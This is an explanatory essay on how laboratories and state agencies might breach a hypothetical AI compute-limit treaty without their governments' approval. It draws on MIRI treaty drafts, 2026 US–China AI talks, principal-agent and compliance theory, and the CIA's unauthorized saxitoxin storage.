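# Violations of an AI treaty by firms and state agencies acting without their leaders' approval

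## What an unsanctioned violation is, and what an AI treaty might forbid

An unsanctioned violation of a treaty is a breach, by a company or a state body, that the country's leaders neither ordered nor approved. Governments sign treaties, but others often carry out the activities that those treaties limit. In artificial intelligence (AI), private firms train most of the leading models, and armed forces and intelligence agencies can run their own projects under secrecy rules.

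Suppose a government signs, in good faith, a treaty that caps the amount of computation anyone may use to train an AI model. It passes a matching law and notifies every laboratory on its territory. A year later one laboratory, close to a result and short of time, lets a training run exceed the cap and records the extra work as maintenance on an older model, without any minister knowing. A foreign intelligence service notices, and the other parties to the treaty have to work out whether the government cheated or its laboratory deceived it.

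No AI treaty of this kind is in force, so any claim about violations is an inference from published proposals, older treaties on other technologies, and existing AI regulation.

### The state as a single actor

The usual way of thinking about cheating is the unitary-state model, in which a state decides as a single actor whether to keep or break a treaty, weighing what it could gain against the chance and consequences of getting caught. The model leaves out laboratories that might break the treaty on their own. Most people who use it know that it is a simplification, but it is convenient because only states are parties to a treaty and a cautious rival plans for the worst that a whole state could do.

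The model underlies some of the most detailed work on verifying AI agreements. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) surveys ways one country could check another's AI projects. Scher and Thiergart both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence. They suggest reading the report as an answer to how the American and Chinese governments would verify each other's compliance with a bilateral deal, and they name "sophisticated and well-resourced nation-state actors" as the primary threat. They assume such an actor may spend billions of dollars on a forbidden AI project and perhaps billions more on defeating the inspectors. They therefore want verification to make cheating orders of magnitude harder, for instance by making a prohibited training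 run take more than a hundred times as long. They present this focus on states as a framing choice. They expect governments to be involved in major future AI projects, note that many of the same tools would also work for regulating companies at home, and leave "less capable adversaries" to later work.

A similar picture appears in the MIRI technical governance team's answer to the objection that countries would cheat. The imagined critic is sure that China would sign and then start a covert project. Part of the team's reply is deterrence. Leaders who believed that superintelligence would kill everyone would threaten to destroy another country's AI infrastructure unless that country could prove its compliance. Such a threat works only if it reaches the person who decides whether to start the project. It would reach the wrong person if a laboratory director made that decision and the president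 who received the threat had never heard of the project.

A reader commented under the same post that drug cartels might build superintelligence. The team replied that this was similar to existing problems of weapons proliferation, and that crackdowns on chip smuggling would be part of the answer. These discussions cover covert state projects and cartels but largely leave out companies and agencies inside a member state. The team does suggest placing American and Chinese auditors inside a company such as OpenAI, which would at least mean monitoring the company itself.

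For detection, the unitary-state model seems mostly adequate, because inspectors who can catch a government hiding a data centre with billions of dollars at its disposal can also catch a firm. The exception is that a state is likely to have a large project, and a team of thirty people on borrowed chips may stay below the size that inspectors look for. The model is less useful once a violation has been detected. Sanctions against a government that had no part in the breach fall on the one body that could have shut the laboratory down. A plan that treats every government as an adversary also makes no use of the police, courts and tax records that a government willing to comply could use against a violator, and that foreign inspectors don't have.

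A state can fail to carry out what its leaders endorse even when nobody is cheating. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, an analysis of the talks between Washington and Beijing on AI safety, argues that without agencies that can evaluate models, define thresholds and authorize follow-through, endorsement by leaders yields "a channel rather than a process".

### Five grades of approval

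How much the leaders had to do with a violation is a matter of degree. By leaders, or the leadership, is meant the head of government and the few ministers and senior officials who can commit the state. Five grades of approval cover the range, and the laboratory from the opening example can illustrate each of them:

- Ordered: the president's office tells the laboratory to run past the cap and pays for the chips.
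- Tolerated: an official briefs the responsible minister on the run, and the minister lets it continue.
- Deliberately not known: the minister suspects something and tells the staff not to send the laboratory's audit upstairs.
- Not known: the work takes place in an army research unit that assumes the new law covers only civilians, and nobody above it has thought to ask.
- Forbidden: the government has told the laboratory in writing to stay under the cap, and the laboratory goes over it in secret.

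The third grade is wilful blindness, in which leaders choose not to learn of a violation because knowing would cause them trouble. The fifth produces what theorists of international cooperation call involuntary defection, in which a state breaks its agreement because its government wants to comply but cannot make its own side do so. Only an ordered violation falls clearly outside the term "unsanctioned". Toleration is a borderline case, because the violation starts lower down but a minister who knows and does nothing has come close to approving it.

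The grade can change during the run. A violation that the leaders did not know of becomes one that they tolerate once a minister receives a memo about it and does not act. The grade can also be unclear, because compartmentation (restricting knowledge to a few cleared people) in a secret programme can leave a defence minister informed and a prime minister ignorant.

Shielding is separate from the five grades because it begins only after somebody discovers the violation, and it can follow any of them. A government shields a violator by protecting it from the consequences, for example by refusing inspectors entry to the site or by declining to prosecute or extradite the laboratory's director. Leaders who ordered a run have an obvious reason to hide it, but leaders who had forbidden it may hide it too, because the laboratory employs the country's best researchers or because an admission would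 be humiliating. So when a government blocks an inspection, outsiders cannot conclude that it approved of what the inspectors were looking for.

### What published proposals would forbid

What counts as a violation depends on what the treaty limits. Published proposals focus on the computation used to train a model, the chips that perform it, and research into better methods.

Computation comes first largely because it can be counted. Scher and Thiergart explain that nobody yet knows how to classify a future AI project as dangerous or safe, so they use the size of a training run as a rough measure of danger, as did the European Union's AI Act of 2024 and an American executive order of 2023. Scher and Thiergart would regard other rules as more ambitious, such as requiring every advanced project to follow a safety case, which is a structured argument that the system is safe. A firm could break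 such a rule by writing a dishonest argument, even if it used no more chips than it had declared.

The fullest treaty texts come from MIRI. One is *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which accompanies the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*; the other is a closely related "illustrative" agreement by the technical governance team. Both aim to stop anyone from building superintelligence, which the annotated draft defines as an AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. The people who wrote that draft call its numbers best guesses that would need further study. They measure training in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual arithmetic steps that a chip performs, and chips in "H100-equivalents", after a widely used Nvidia processor. As of December 2025 the compute thresholds were these:

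| Activity | Rule in *A Tentative Draft* |
|---|---|
| Training run below 10²² FLOP | Free of oversight |
| Training run from 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | The state must report it before it starts, with the code; inspectors may monitor or pause it |
| Any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
| Post-training run above 10²³ FLOP | Banned |
| Chip cluster above 16 H100-equivalents | Only in a declared facility, under monitoring |
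| Smaller sets of chips | May stay undeclared if the owner does not link them into a larger cluster or use them for banned training |

Post-training means further training of a model after its first, general training. The draft's definition also includes any training of a model that already existed when the treaty took effect. An agency that further trains an existing model is therefore subject to the lower cap.

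Quite small groups could cross these thresholds. The draft gives the price of sixteen H100 chips as about $500,000 in 2025. Sixteen is also the most that an owner may keep undeclared, and three ordinary eight-chip servers in one building make a cluster that the state must declare. The draft rates an H100 at 990 trillion operations a second, and a reasonable working assumption is that a training run gets 40 per cent of that in practice. At that rate, sixteen chips need about 18 days to reach the reporting threshold, six months to reach the ban on post-training and five years to reach the general ban. The cluster rule therefore protects the general cap well but the post-training cap much less, and a company department or military unit with a modest equipment budget could exceed the post-training cap without owning anything it had to register.

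Chips missed by the inventory would let a violator pass the 10²⁴ cap sooner. The MIRI post on cheating gives a guess of between 10,000 and 500,000 H100-equivalents for the number of missed chips, but stresses that nobody knows. By the same arithmetic, 10,000 of them working together could pass the cap in about three days.

Limits on research are the least developed part of the scheme. The technical governance team proposes a category of Restricted Research, covering work that would make AI systems more capable, make them use computation more efficiently, or undermine verification. The team says it does not yet have a good working definition of the category. As a supporting rule, it suggests that anyone training above 10²² FLOP be allowed to use only techniques on an approved list. It also cites early findings that, in one sample, about two-thirds of innovations were developed with less computing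 power than sixteen H100s provide, and about two-thirds used less than 10²² FLOP in their experiments. A handful of people could do forbidden research of that sort inside a firm that obeyed every rule about chips, perhaps without the chief executive finding out. The team finds some reassurance in the small number of people who matter, since it estimates that the top AI companies have around 5,000 technical staff and that the critical group numbers in the hundreds. This becomes less reassuring as AI systems do more of the research themselves.

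The annotated draft covers bodies within the state as well as the state itself. Each party promises not to exceed the training caps and "to not permit any entity within its jurisdiction" to exceed them. A party that discovers a run above the caps must halt it and report it to a new International Superintelligence Agency, and may let it resume only with the agency's approval. A government that discovers its laboratory's hidden run and doesn't report it would therefore commit a new breach, regardless of what it knew before. It is less clear whether a government "permits" a run it never heard of, and the answer depends on how far a state must go in controlling private parties. The draft's first article is stricter because it requires each party to "prohibit and prevent" the development of superintelligence within its borders.

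Under the draft's definitions, AI development that breaks the training limits without the agency's authorization "shall be assumed to have the aim of creating artificial superintelligence". The definition makes no exception for a careless engineer or a disobedient firm, so the laboratory in the opening example would count as attempting to create the superintelligence that the treaty exists to prevent. The technical governance team envisages penalties ranging from sanctions to the destruction of AI infrastructure. It is therefore important that the parties find out who, if anyone, ordered the violation before they act. The draft includes a dispute procedure meant to minimize unnecessary "protective actions".

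The agency's director-general may also change the thresholds immediately when delay would pose a security risk. The change lasts thirty days unless the agency's fifteen-member council extends it. A run that was lawful when it began could therefore become a violation partway through, before the agency had told the ministry and the ministry had told the firm.

### US–China talks as of December 2026

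The United States and China have held talks on AI but have agreed to nothing close to such limits. In May 2024 officials met in Geneva to discuss military uses of AI. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* calls the meeting a mismatch because the Americans sent technical experts while the Chinese sent political and foreign-policy officials. According to the Asia Society analysis, talks on AI safety were among the main results of the summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping in Beijing in May 2026. In early September, Chen (2026) reported in *US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue* that the two countries were preparing for the first official talks devoted wholly to AI since Trump returned to office, with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent leading the American side.

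Xi then made a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September. Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) summarized the White House fact sheet, which listed a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with the next meeting by November, and a channel for communication about incidents. The fact sheet also recorded an agreement to call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026), which gave China's version, also listed the dialogue and the channel but used only the term "artificial intelligence". CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that the summit as a whole produced no major breakthroughs. Analysts interviewed for ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) thought substantial cooperation unlikely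 anytime soon because both governments see AI as a field of military and economic competition.

The incident channel is the part most relevant to unsanctioned violations. A government that found one of its own laboratories over a limit would need a way to tell the other side before the other side found out. But as Berkowitz noted, it is unclear which incidents would call for using the channel or what each government would have to disclose. There is also no limit yet for a laboratory to exceed. Bessent said on 10 November that the two sides expected to exchange practices for testing advanced models before release, but Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails (Reuters, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026).

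Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November for the third time that year, with AI chips and export controls still in dispute (Ng, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, 2026). Xi called for coordination against AI security risks and for AI to stay under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that Trump spoke out the same day against global rules that might constrain the technology.

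The one new substantive point came from Bessent, who said the leaders had agreed that neither country should launch a major military operation without a human being involved (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, pointed out that neither side has explained how this will work. Compliance would in any case rest with commanders and the people who build their systems. In the same remarks, Bessent played down a difference between his department and the Commerce Department over chip restrictions, saying officials were "all committed to following President Trump's instructions".

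As of early December, neither government appears to have announced that the November round of the dialogue took place. Trump and Xi expect to meet for a fourth time in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

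## Why leaders lose control of compliance

Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, argue that mutual restraint on frontier AI is the rational choice for each state. That may well be true of states, but the people who would have to show restraint are in laboratories, army units and intelligence services, and a limit that makes sense to a president can seriously harm their interests.

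### Principals and agents

Economists and political scientists call this a principal-agent problem. A principal gives someone a task, and an agent carries it out. Under an AI treaty the leadership would be the principal and a firm or state body would be the agent. (The term fits an army unit better than a private company, which works for its owners and only has to stay within limits that the state sets.)

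The problem starts when leaders and laboratories have different aims. If the treaty collapses, the leadership must deal with the consequences, while a laboratory that secretly trains a better model keeps most of the gain. Its director may also believe that foreign rivals are cheating and that someone at home should keep up.

Different aims matter mainly because leaders can't watch the laboratory at work. Officials rely mostly on the laboratory to tell them what its chips are computing. Secrecy leaves them knowing even less, which helped a few CIA employees keep a toxin for years after President Nixon had ordered such stocks destroyed. Leaders can send auditors or demand computing logs, but oversight costs money, slows lawful work and exposes secrets to more people, so they limit it and fall well short of knowing everything.

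Foreign inspectors know even less than the host government. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) treats how to tell whether a corporate violation is "government-backed" as an open problem. It also suggests that a host government or cloud provider could reasonably be expected to notice a violation on its own territory or hardware sooner than an international verifier. A treaty would therefore depend on governments being willing to look for violations.

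Feaver (2003), in *Armed servants*, applies this theory to the armed forces, treating civilian leaders as principals who monitor military agents. He argues that officers' obedience depends on whether they expect civilians to catch and punish misbehaviour. *Civilian Rumsfeld*, the Ashbrook Center's review of the book, describes the principal's question as whether the agent is "working" or "shirking", and adds that leaders are likely to monitor less intrusively when monitoring is more burdensome.

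Shirking includes resisting a leader's policy as well as idleness. *Toward a Theory of Civil–Military Punishment* (Bessner and Lorber, 2012) applies the term to Douglas MacArthur's insubordination during the Korean War and to Colin Powell's scuttling of President Clinton's plan to let gay people serve openly. Truman dismissed MacArthur, but Powell stayed in his post. An agent that expects to be treated like Powell has little to fear from monitoring, and a laboratory that employs the country's best AI researchers might expect that treatment.

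LSE's *Principals, agents and passing the buck* (2021) argues that leaders also delegate to shift blame. This casts doubt on the theory's assumption so far that leaders would like to know more than they do. Some experimental evidence suggests that delegation lets people distance themselves psychologically from wrongdoing.

### Organisations with their own routines

An organisation can break a treaty even when its staff share its leaders' goals. In *Conceptual Models and the Cuban Missile Crisis*, Allison (1968) attacked the idea that government policy comes from a single rational decision-maker. He explained the American blockade of Cuba in three ways: as a calculated national choice, as the output of large organisations following their procedures, and as the result of bargaining among officials.

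The organisational explanation matters most for compliance. No leader can attend to everything, so a government divides its problems among departments. Each department then recruits its own people, relies on its own reports about its part of the world, and acts through procedures it already has. Leaders can start or stop a routine, but can seldom invent a new one on the spot. The US Air Force's Tactical Air Command, one of Allison's examples, designed its planes and trained its pilots to fight enemy aircraft. It hardly changed this focus when wars like the one in Vietnam made close support of ground troops the more likely task.

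The same could happen with a compute threshold. Suppose an army research unit buys chips with the procurement form it uses for radios, which has no line for training runs. The unit could exceed the post-training cap without anyone deciding to, and the minister would get no warning because none of the unit's regular reports covers the subject. This violation would rank as "not known" on the scale of approval. Harsher penalties would do little to prevent such violations until someone changed the form.

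*Rethinking Allison's Models* (Bendor and Hammond, 1992) examined the logic of all three models and concluded that they needed substantial reformulation. In the second edition of *Essence of Decision*, the book that grew out of the original paper, Allison and Zelikow concede that new evidence had shown some of the earlier explanations of the crisis to be incorrect. The central claim also became milder. Allison first wrote that leaders could disturb the behaviour of organisations but not substantially control it. The later wording, quoted in Defense.info's *Crisis Management and Decision-Making*, is that leaders can "rarely precisely control" it. Even the milder claim implies problems for an AI treaty, because keeping dozens of organisations under a numerical cap takes precise control.

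Routines can also help officials comply with a treaty. *On Compliance* (Chayes and Chayes, 1993) points out that a treaty gives a bureaucracy an authoritative rule, and bureaucracies normally follow rules. An official who argues for outright violation "bears a heavy burden of persuasion". Opponents inside the government therefore tend to argue about what the treaty's words mean.

Chayes and Chayes give the example of the Reagan administration's plan for a space-based missile defence. Congress insisted that tests respect the traditional reading of the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, so the Defense Department set up a legal unit, nominally independent of the programme, to check every proposed test against internal rules. The unit applied those rules conscientiously. But the rules were classified, no Soviet lawyer had approved them, and whether a test passed usually depended on design features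 that outsiders could not necessarily observe. Chayes and Chayes doubt that the United States would have accepted Soviet tests on the same terms. Other countries would have much the same reason to doubt an AI laboratory whose own lawyers decided that a training run counted as maintenance, even if the lawyers were honest.

### Promises that leaders cannot keep

Putnam (1988) examined how divisions within governments affect international bargaining. He described negotiation as a two-level game, in which a leader sits at one table with foreign counterparts and at another with domestic legislators, agencies and interest groups. A deal has to be acceptable at both. Putnam uses "ratification" to mean any domestic process needed to endorse or implement the agreement, whether or not it involves a vote. For example, ratification fails if a government agrees an austerity programme with the International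 Monetary Fund but the country's labour unions withhold the cooperation the programme needs.

Putnam distinguishes two ways a government can break a promise. In voluntary defection, it reneges because it prefers to. In involuntary defection, it cannot get the agreement ratified at home. For example, Congress refused to abolish a customs rule called the American Selling Price after American negotiators had agreed to abolish it, and Prime Minister Sato of Japan could not deliver what he had promised President Nixon on textiles. At the Bonn summit of 1978, the negotiators seem to have worried more about whether President Carter could carry out his energy commitments than about whether he would cheat on them. Putnam concludes that fear of involuntary defection can be just as fatal to cooperation as fear of cheating.

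Robert Putnam uses the term "win-set" for all the agreements that would gain enough support at home. The smaller the win-set, the greater the risk of involuntary defection, in which a leader wants to comply but cannot. A compute cap far below what a country's laboratories already use would have little support among the people who had to carry it out.

The agreements in Putnam's cases mostly failed in public, where the leader could see the failure and tell the other side. A training cap would depend on laboratories continuing to comply every day, and a laboratory that stopped would hide this from its own government. A leader who breaks the treaty on purpose also has a reason to present the breach as involuntary, and outsiders may be unable to tell the difference. Putnam thinks concern for reputation limits this deception, but he doesn't say how much.

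### Capacity or enforcement

How the other parties should respond to a breach depends partly on why breaches happen, and scholars disagreed about this in the 1990s. The managerial school, centred on Chayes and Chayes, holds that states seldom break treaties on purpose. Chayes and Chayes call the general tendency to comply a background assumption that nobody can prove. They attribute most failures to comply to ambiguous wording, limited capacity to carry out the obligation, and the time that large social or economic changes take.

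The argument about capacity fits AI best. Only states test nuclear weapons, so a state can obey a ban on atmospheric tests simply by not testing. A treaty on sulphur dioxide is also an agreement among states, but it is meant to change what power stations and drivers do, and for that a government needs laws, detailed regulations, technical judgement, money and staff. Even rich countries fall short. Inspectors in Iraq found that the country's nuclear weapons programme had used suppliers in the United States and West Germany, where one would expect export controls to be at their best. A limit on AI training would resemble the sulphur treaty, since private firms do most of the training.

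Chayes and Chayes also argue that a treaty needs only an "acceptable" level of compliance. For example, American police seem comfortable with average highway speeds about ten miles an hour over the limit. The ABM Treaty stayed in force through years of dispute over a Soviet radar at Krasnoyarsk, which the Soviet Union eventually admitted was a breach.

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, replied that states' good record of complying with treaties proves little, because states choose which treaties to sign. They imagine a school board member who favours cuts to music budgets. She counts about as many mistakes at concerts in her own district, where the orchestras have lost 75 per cent of their rehearsals, as in a rival district that has made no cuts. Her district's orchestras may have switched to easier music. The equivalent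 of difficulty for a treaty is depth, which is how far the treaty makes states depart from what they would have done without it. Many arms agreements were shallow by this measure. SALT II, a US–Soviet treaty on nuclear arsenals, allowed the number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50 to 70 per cent.

Deeper treaties need heavier punishments because the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of cooperating. Downs and colleagues illustrate this with two states that would each charge tariffs of 100 per cent without a treaty. The threat of returning to high tariffs for two periods can sustain a 5 per cent cut, but even the threat of returning to them permanently can sustain a cut of only about 37 per cent. A later article, *Enforcement and the Evolution of Cooperation* (Downs 1998), reports a correlation of 0.74 between depth and enforcement across a set of environmental agreements. This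 fits the theory, though governments that are serious about a problem may simply be more willing to accept both deep commitments and strong enforcement.

By this standard, a treaty like the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft would be extremely deep, because it would require the leading developers to give up most of what they plan to do. High compliance with shallow treaties is therefore weak evidence that these developers would obey this one.

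The strongest case against the managerial school is the Washington Naval Treaty of the 1920s, which Downs and colleagues describe as both the most ambitious arms control agreement ever and the one with the most compliance problems. Two American aircraft carriers displaced nearly 36,000 tons each, against a limit of 33,000, and the Japanese cruiser *Atago* exceeded its announced size by 20 per cent. Ambiguous treaty wording does not explain excesses that large. But Downs and colleagues treat Japan and the United States as single actors, as they do in their tariff model, although somebody in a navy or a shipyard had to draw the plans. The extra tonnage could have been deliberate without the cabinet knowing about it.

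Both schools ask whether a violation was deliberate, but the answer can differ between the violator and the leadership when they are different people. A laboratory may break a cap on purpose while its government, with six inspectors and a vague statute, tries but fails to stop it. Chayes and Chayes would then be right about the government, and Downs and colleagues about the laboratory.

A government in that position needs clearer rules and more trained staff, which sanctions will not provide. Assistance can help, but only if the government wants to use it. Ministers who prefer not to know about violations can accept the training and still not read the audits.

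Deterrence still matters for the laboratory. Downs and colleagues hold that a punishment must hurt the transgressor at least as much as the violation could benefit it, but a sanction on the country's exports may barely affect the laboratory. The government has to pass the punishment on, through fines, lost licences or prison. Downs comes close to this point when he describes enforcement as a way of shaping what state leaders and bureaucrats expect to happen after a breach. He adds that a government can more easily win over its own firms if it can point to a formal penalty for foreign rivals that break the rules. He also notes that if one member keeps violating, the others may retaliate by policing their own industries less aggressively. This would be dangerous under an AI treaty, because one country's unauthorized violation could lead several others to tolerate violations.

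### When ignorance is cheaper than oversight

A small model shows when a government would rather not look. The numbers are invented, and only their relative sizes matter.

A laboratory gains 100 from a violation and pays a domestic penalty of 400 if its own government catches it. Without special oversight, the chance of being caught is 5 per cent. The expected penalty is 0.05 × 400 = 20, less than the gain, so the laboratory goes ahead. Oversight costs the government 20 and raises the chance to 30 per cent. This raises the expected penalty to 0.30 × 400 = 120, more than the gain, so the laboratory stays under the cap.

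Whether the government pays for the oversight depends on the penalty it expects for a violation. Suppose the other parties detect half of all violations and impose a penalty worth 200 on the state. If the state is liable for any violation on its territory, going without oversight leads to an average penalty of 0.50 × 200 = 100, so spending 20 to avoid it is worthwhile. If the state is liable only when its leaders knew, it faces no penalty when they never looked, so spending 20 on oversight saves it nothing.

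| When the state pays | Outside detection | Expected cost without oversight | Cost with oversight | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| For any violation | 50% | 100 | 20 | Oversight |
| Only if leaders knew | 50% | 0 | 20 | Ignorance |
| For any violation | 5% | 10 | 20 | No oversight |

A rule that spares ignorant leaders rewards wilful blindness, even though it sounds fair. It also makes no use of the host government's head start over foreign inspectors. The United States came close to applying such a rule after a Chinese firm sold ring magnets to Pakistan. Penalizing the state for every violation removes the reward for ignorance, provided that outsiders detect enough violations. If they detect 5 per cent, the expected treaty penalty is only 10, half the cost of oversight. With these numbers, a government has a selfish reason to police its laboratories only if outsiders detect more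 than 10 per cent of violations.

An intermediate rule would make the state pay if its leaders knew of a violation or neglected reasonable checks, a standard lawyers call due diligence. At 50 per cent detection, the choice is again between 100 and 20, and a government that checked properly but missed a violation owes nothing.

The model also assumes that the laboratory fears discovery only by its own government. If the government also punished violations that foreigners exposed, the laboratory would face a 52.5 per cent chance of being caught by one side or the other (treating the two as independent). Its expected penalty would be 210, and it would comply without any extra oversight. So the laboratory in the model breaks the cap because it expects its government to shield it from punishment after a foreign discovery. It would comply if it thought the chance of punishment after such a discovery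 was above about 42 per cent. A believable promise to prosecute could therefore replace a good deal of inspection, but not when outsiders catch only 5 per cent of violations.

The laboratory must also believe that its own government would punish it. If it expects to be punished only three out of four times it is caught, the expected penalty under oversight drops from 120 to 90, which is too low to deter it.

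The closest published model to this one is about corruption. In *Plausible deniability* (Strayhorn 2019), politicians can act corruptly themselves or through an agent, and "rogue agents" sometimes do so unprompted. Voters who learn of the corruption cannot always tell who was behind it, and it can be rational for them to re-elect a politician who may be innocent. Politicians delegate more of the wrongdoing when they expect lenience. If treaty partners take the place of the voters, the result is much the same as in the table. Strayhorn also finds that as transparency increases, lenience rises over some ranges and falls over others, so better monitoring would not necessarily make treaty partners steadily stricter.

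Livernois and McKenna (1996), in *Truth or Consequences?*, start from evidence that a surprisingly large share of firms meet pollution standards even though the expected penalties are low. They add a duty to self-report and stronger enforcement powers to the usual model, and find that under plausible conditions lower fines produce higher compliance. A heavy fine for an admitted breach gives a firm a reason to file a false report. Raising the laboratory's penalty from 400 to 4,000 might deter some violations, but it would also discourage anyone who had made a mistake from reporting it.

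### Many organisations, each with a small risk

A large country would have many firms and agencies to supervise. Suppose 40 of them could break the treaty, and each has an independent 2 per cent chance of doing so in any year. The chance that all 40 comply in a given year is 0.98^40, or about 45 per cent, so the chance of at least one violation is about 55 per cent. Over five years, it rises to about 98 per cent. To bring the yearly chance of a violation down to 10 per cent, the government would have to cut each organisation's risk to about 0.26 per cent.

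A sincere government whose organisations each comply in 98 years out of 100 would still have a violation on its territory in most years. If outsiders detected half of the violations, they would find one or more in about one year in three. A rival that treats every discovery as proof of bad faith would soon wrongly conclude that the government was insincere.

Under many treaties, a few violations that leaders didn't approve would be tolerable. One cheating power station hardly changes a country's sulphur emissions, so Chayes and Chayes's idea of an acceptable level of compliance works well there. It is poorly suited to a ban on superintelligence, because the ban's proponents think one successful project could be enough to cause the disaster they want to prevent.

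Organisations are unlikely to act independently, because they hear the same rumours of a foreign breakthrough, read the same unclear regulation, and notice when the inspectorate loses half its staff. If 40 organisations each have an average 2 per cent chance of violating the treaty in a given year, and they do act independently, the chance of at least one violation that year is 55 per cent. In an extreme case of shared influence, nobody violates in nine years out of ten, and in the tenth year each organisation has a 20 per cent chance of doing so. The chance of at least one violation in a given year then falls to about 10 per cent, but the bad year brings about eight violations at once, and foreign governments that discovered eight would find it hard to believe that nobody had given an order. Shared information can also reduce violations, since one well-publicized prosecution may frighten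 the other 39 organisations into compliance.

The organisations are unlikely to be equally risky, either. If four have a 20 per cent chance each and the other 36 have none, the yearly chance of at least one violation is 59 per cent, close to the original figure. But the government then needs to watch only those four, if it can identify them.

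## Small units that kept what had been banned: the CIA and a South Korean laboratory

Risky organisations can be hard to identify in advance. In two well-documented cases, the violators worked in units so small that no minister would have thought to list them. In 1970, three people in a chemistry branch of the US Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) kept a poison that President Nixon had told the government to destroy. Thirty years later, about fourteen scientists at a South Korean institute enriched uranium without telling international inspectors or, according to the South Korean government, their own government.

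### Nixon's two orders

On 25 November 1969 Nixon renounced biological weapons, confined American work on them to defensive research, and asked the Defense Department how to dispose of the existing stocks. This left the status of toxins unclear. Toxins are poisons made by living things, but they are not alive and cannot spread from person to person, so an official could plausibly call them either biological or chemical. After a further review, Nixon decided on 14 February 1970 that the United States would destroy its toxin weapons and any toxin stocks it did not need for defensive research. He also confined military toxin programmes to defensive research, whether the toxins came from organisms or from chemical synthesis.

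Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, sent a memorandum on each decision to several senior officials, including Richard Helms, the director of the CIA. The decisions directly affected the CIA, which had worked on biological weapons since 1952 with the Army's Special Operations Division at Fort Detrick in Maryland. By the late 1960s the division mainly looked after a small stockpile for the agency, at about $75,000 a year. The stockpile included saxitoxin, a nerve poison that is very difficult to extract from shellfish. The only known operational use of saxitoxin was in May 1960, when the pilot Gary Powers flew a U-2 spy plane over the Soviet Union with a poisoned pin hidden in a silver dollar. The pin gave him the option of suicide, but he did not use it.

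The main source for what happened next is *Unauthorized Storage of Toxic Agents* (1976), the published hearings of the Church Committee, a Senate committee under Frank Church that investigated the intelligence agencies.

### Eleven grams in a freezer

Nathan Gordon ran the Chemistry Branch of the CIA's Technical Services Division. On 16 February 1970 he drafted a memorandum to Helms for Thomas Karamessines, the head of covert operations, to sign. Gordon warned that the agency's stockpile was not on Fort Detrick's inventory and that the Army might destroy it along with its own stocks. He said a private laboratory in Baltimore had agreed to store the stockpile if Helms wanted to keep it. Gordon's superior, Sidney Gottlieb, decided to end the project instead of sending the memorandum. Gordon then went to Fort Detrick and told the Army to do what it wanted with the CIA's material.

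According to the Church Committee's *Testimony of Nathan Gordon*, an Army project officer named Charles Senseney telephoned Gordon some days later. Before listing the CIA's stock for destruction, the Army wanted to know whether the agency wanted to keep its five grams of saxitoxin. Gordon consulted his project officer, David Boston, and a technical consultant, then said yes. Senseney testified that he had probably spoken to Gordon by telephone at some point but remembered no particular call. The branch put the containers in a freezer in a locked storeroom in Washington and told nobody higher up.

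The Army had sent more than Gordon expected. One can held 5.000 grams and the other 5.927 grams. The storeroom already held about half a gram, which brought the total to 11.405 grams. A CIA official told the committee that this was enough to kill at least 14,000 people if swallowed, and many more if injected. Gordon said he learned of the extra six grams only in 1975. Senator Richard Schweiker found this hard to believe, because each can had a label on top describing its contents.

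Gordon kept the toxin mainly because it had been so expensive to make. When CIA officials questioned him in 1975, he told them that it "simply made no sense to destroy it", particularly as there would be no future source. He told the senators that years of expensive research had gone into the toxin, that five grams was a realistic quantity for work on immunization, and that the agency might one day need more suicide pills. He and his colleagues were keeping it in case somebody found a use for it, but nobody at the CIA did any research with it, and Gordon could recall no request for such material in his five years there.

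### How the ban came not to apply

Gordon denied that he had disobeyed the president. He offered two readings of the order under which the toxin fell outside it.

One of Gordon's arguments was that saxitoxin was a chemical. He and his colleagues, who were chemists and microbiologists, regarded it as a highly lethal chemical agent, and Nixon had not ordered chemical agents destroyed. The White House announcement gave him some support by describing toxins as "chemical substances, not living organisms", but Nixon had issued it to bring toxins under the ban. Senator Walter Mondale read the relevant passages aloud, and Gordon eventually conceded that the president must have meant to include substances like shellfish toxin.

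His other reading was that the order bound only the Defense Department, because Nixon had referred to "military programs" and the CIA is not a military organisation. This argument is slightly stronger, since both memoranda gave the Secretary of Defense the job of recommending how to dispose of the stocks. But Kissinger had also addressed both memoranda to the director of the CIA, and Helms answered "Certainly" when counsel asked whether the president's order applied to his agency.

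The best evidence against both readings is Gordon's draft memorandum. Two days after the announcement, he wrote in it that the president had now "included all toxin weapons", and he listed 5.193 grams of paralytic shellfish poison under toxins. He also asked the director to choose whether to keep the stockpile, which would have been unnecessary if the order did not affect the CIA. When Senator Walter Huddleston raised this with him and suggested that he had changed his mind to find a loophole, Gordon replied, "We rethought the question of shellfish toxin."

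So Gordon had read the rule one way when he expected his superiors to decide, and another way once the decision was his. He was not necessarily lying in 1975. Helms, who sat through the testimony, thought that Gordon had acted from "perfectly decent motives", and people who have spent years on something can persuade themselves that a ban on it was meant for somebody else. But the reinterpretation had much the same effect on the rule whether or not it was sincere.

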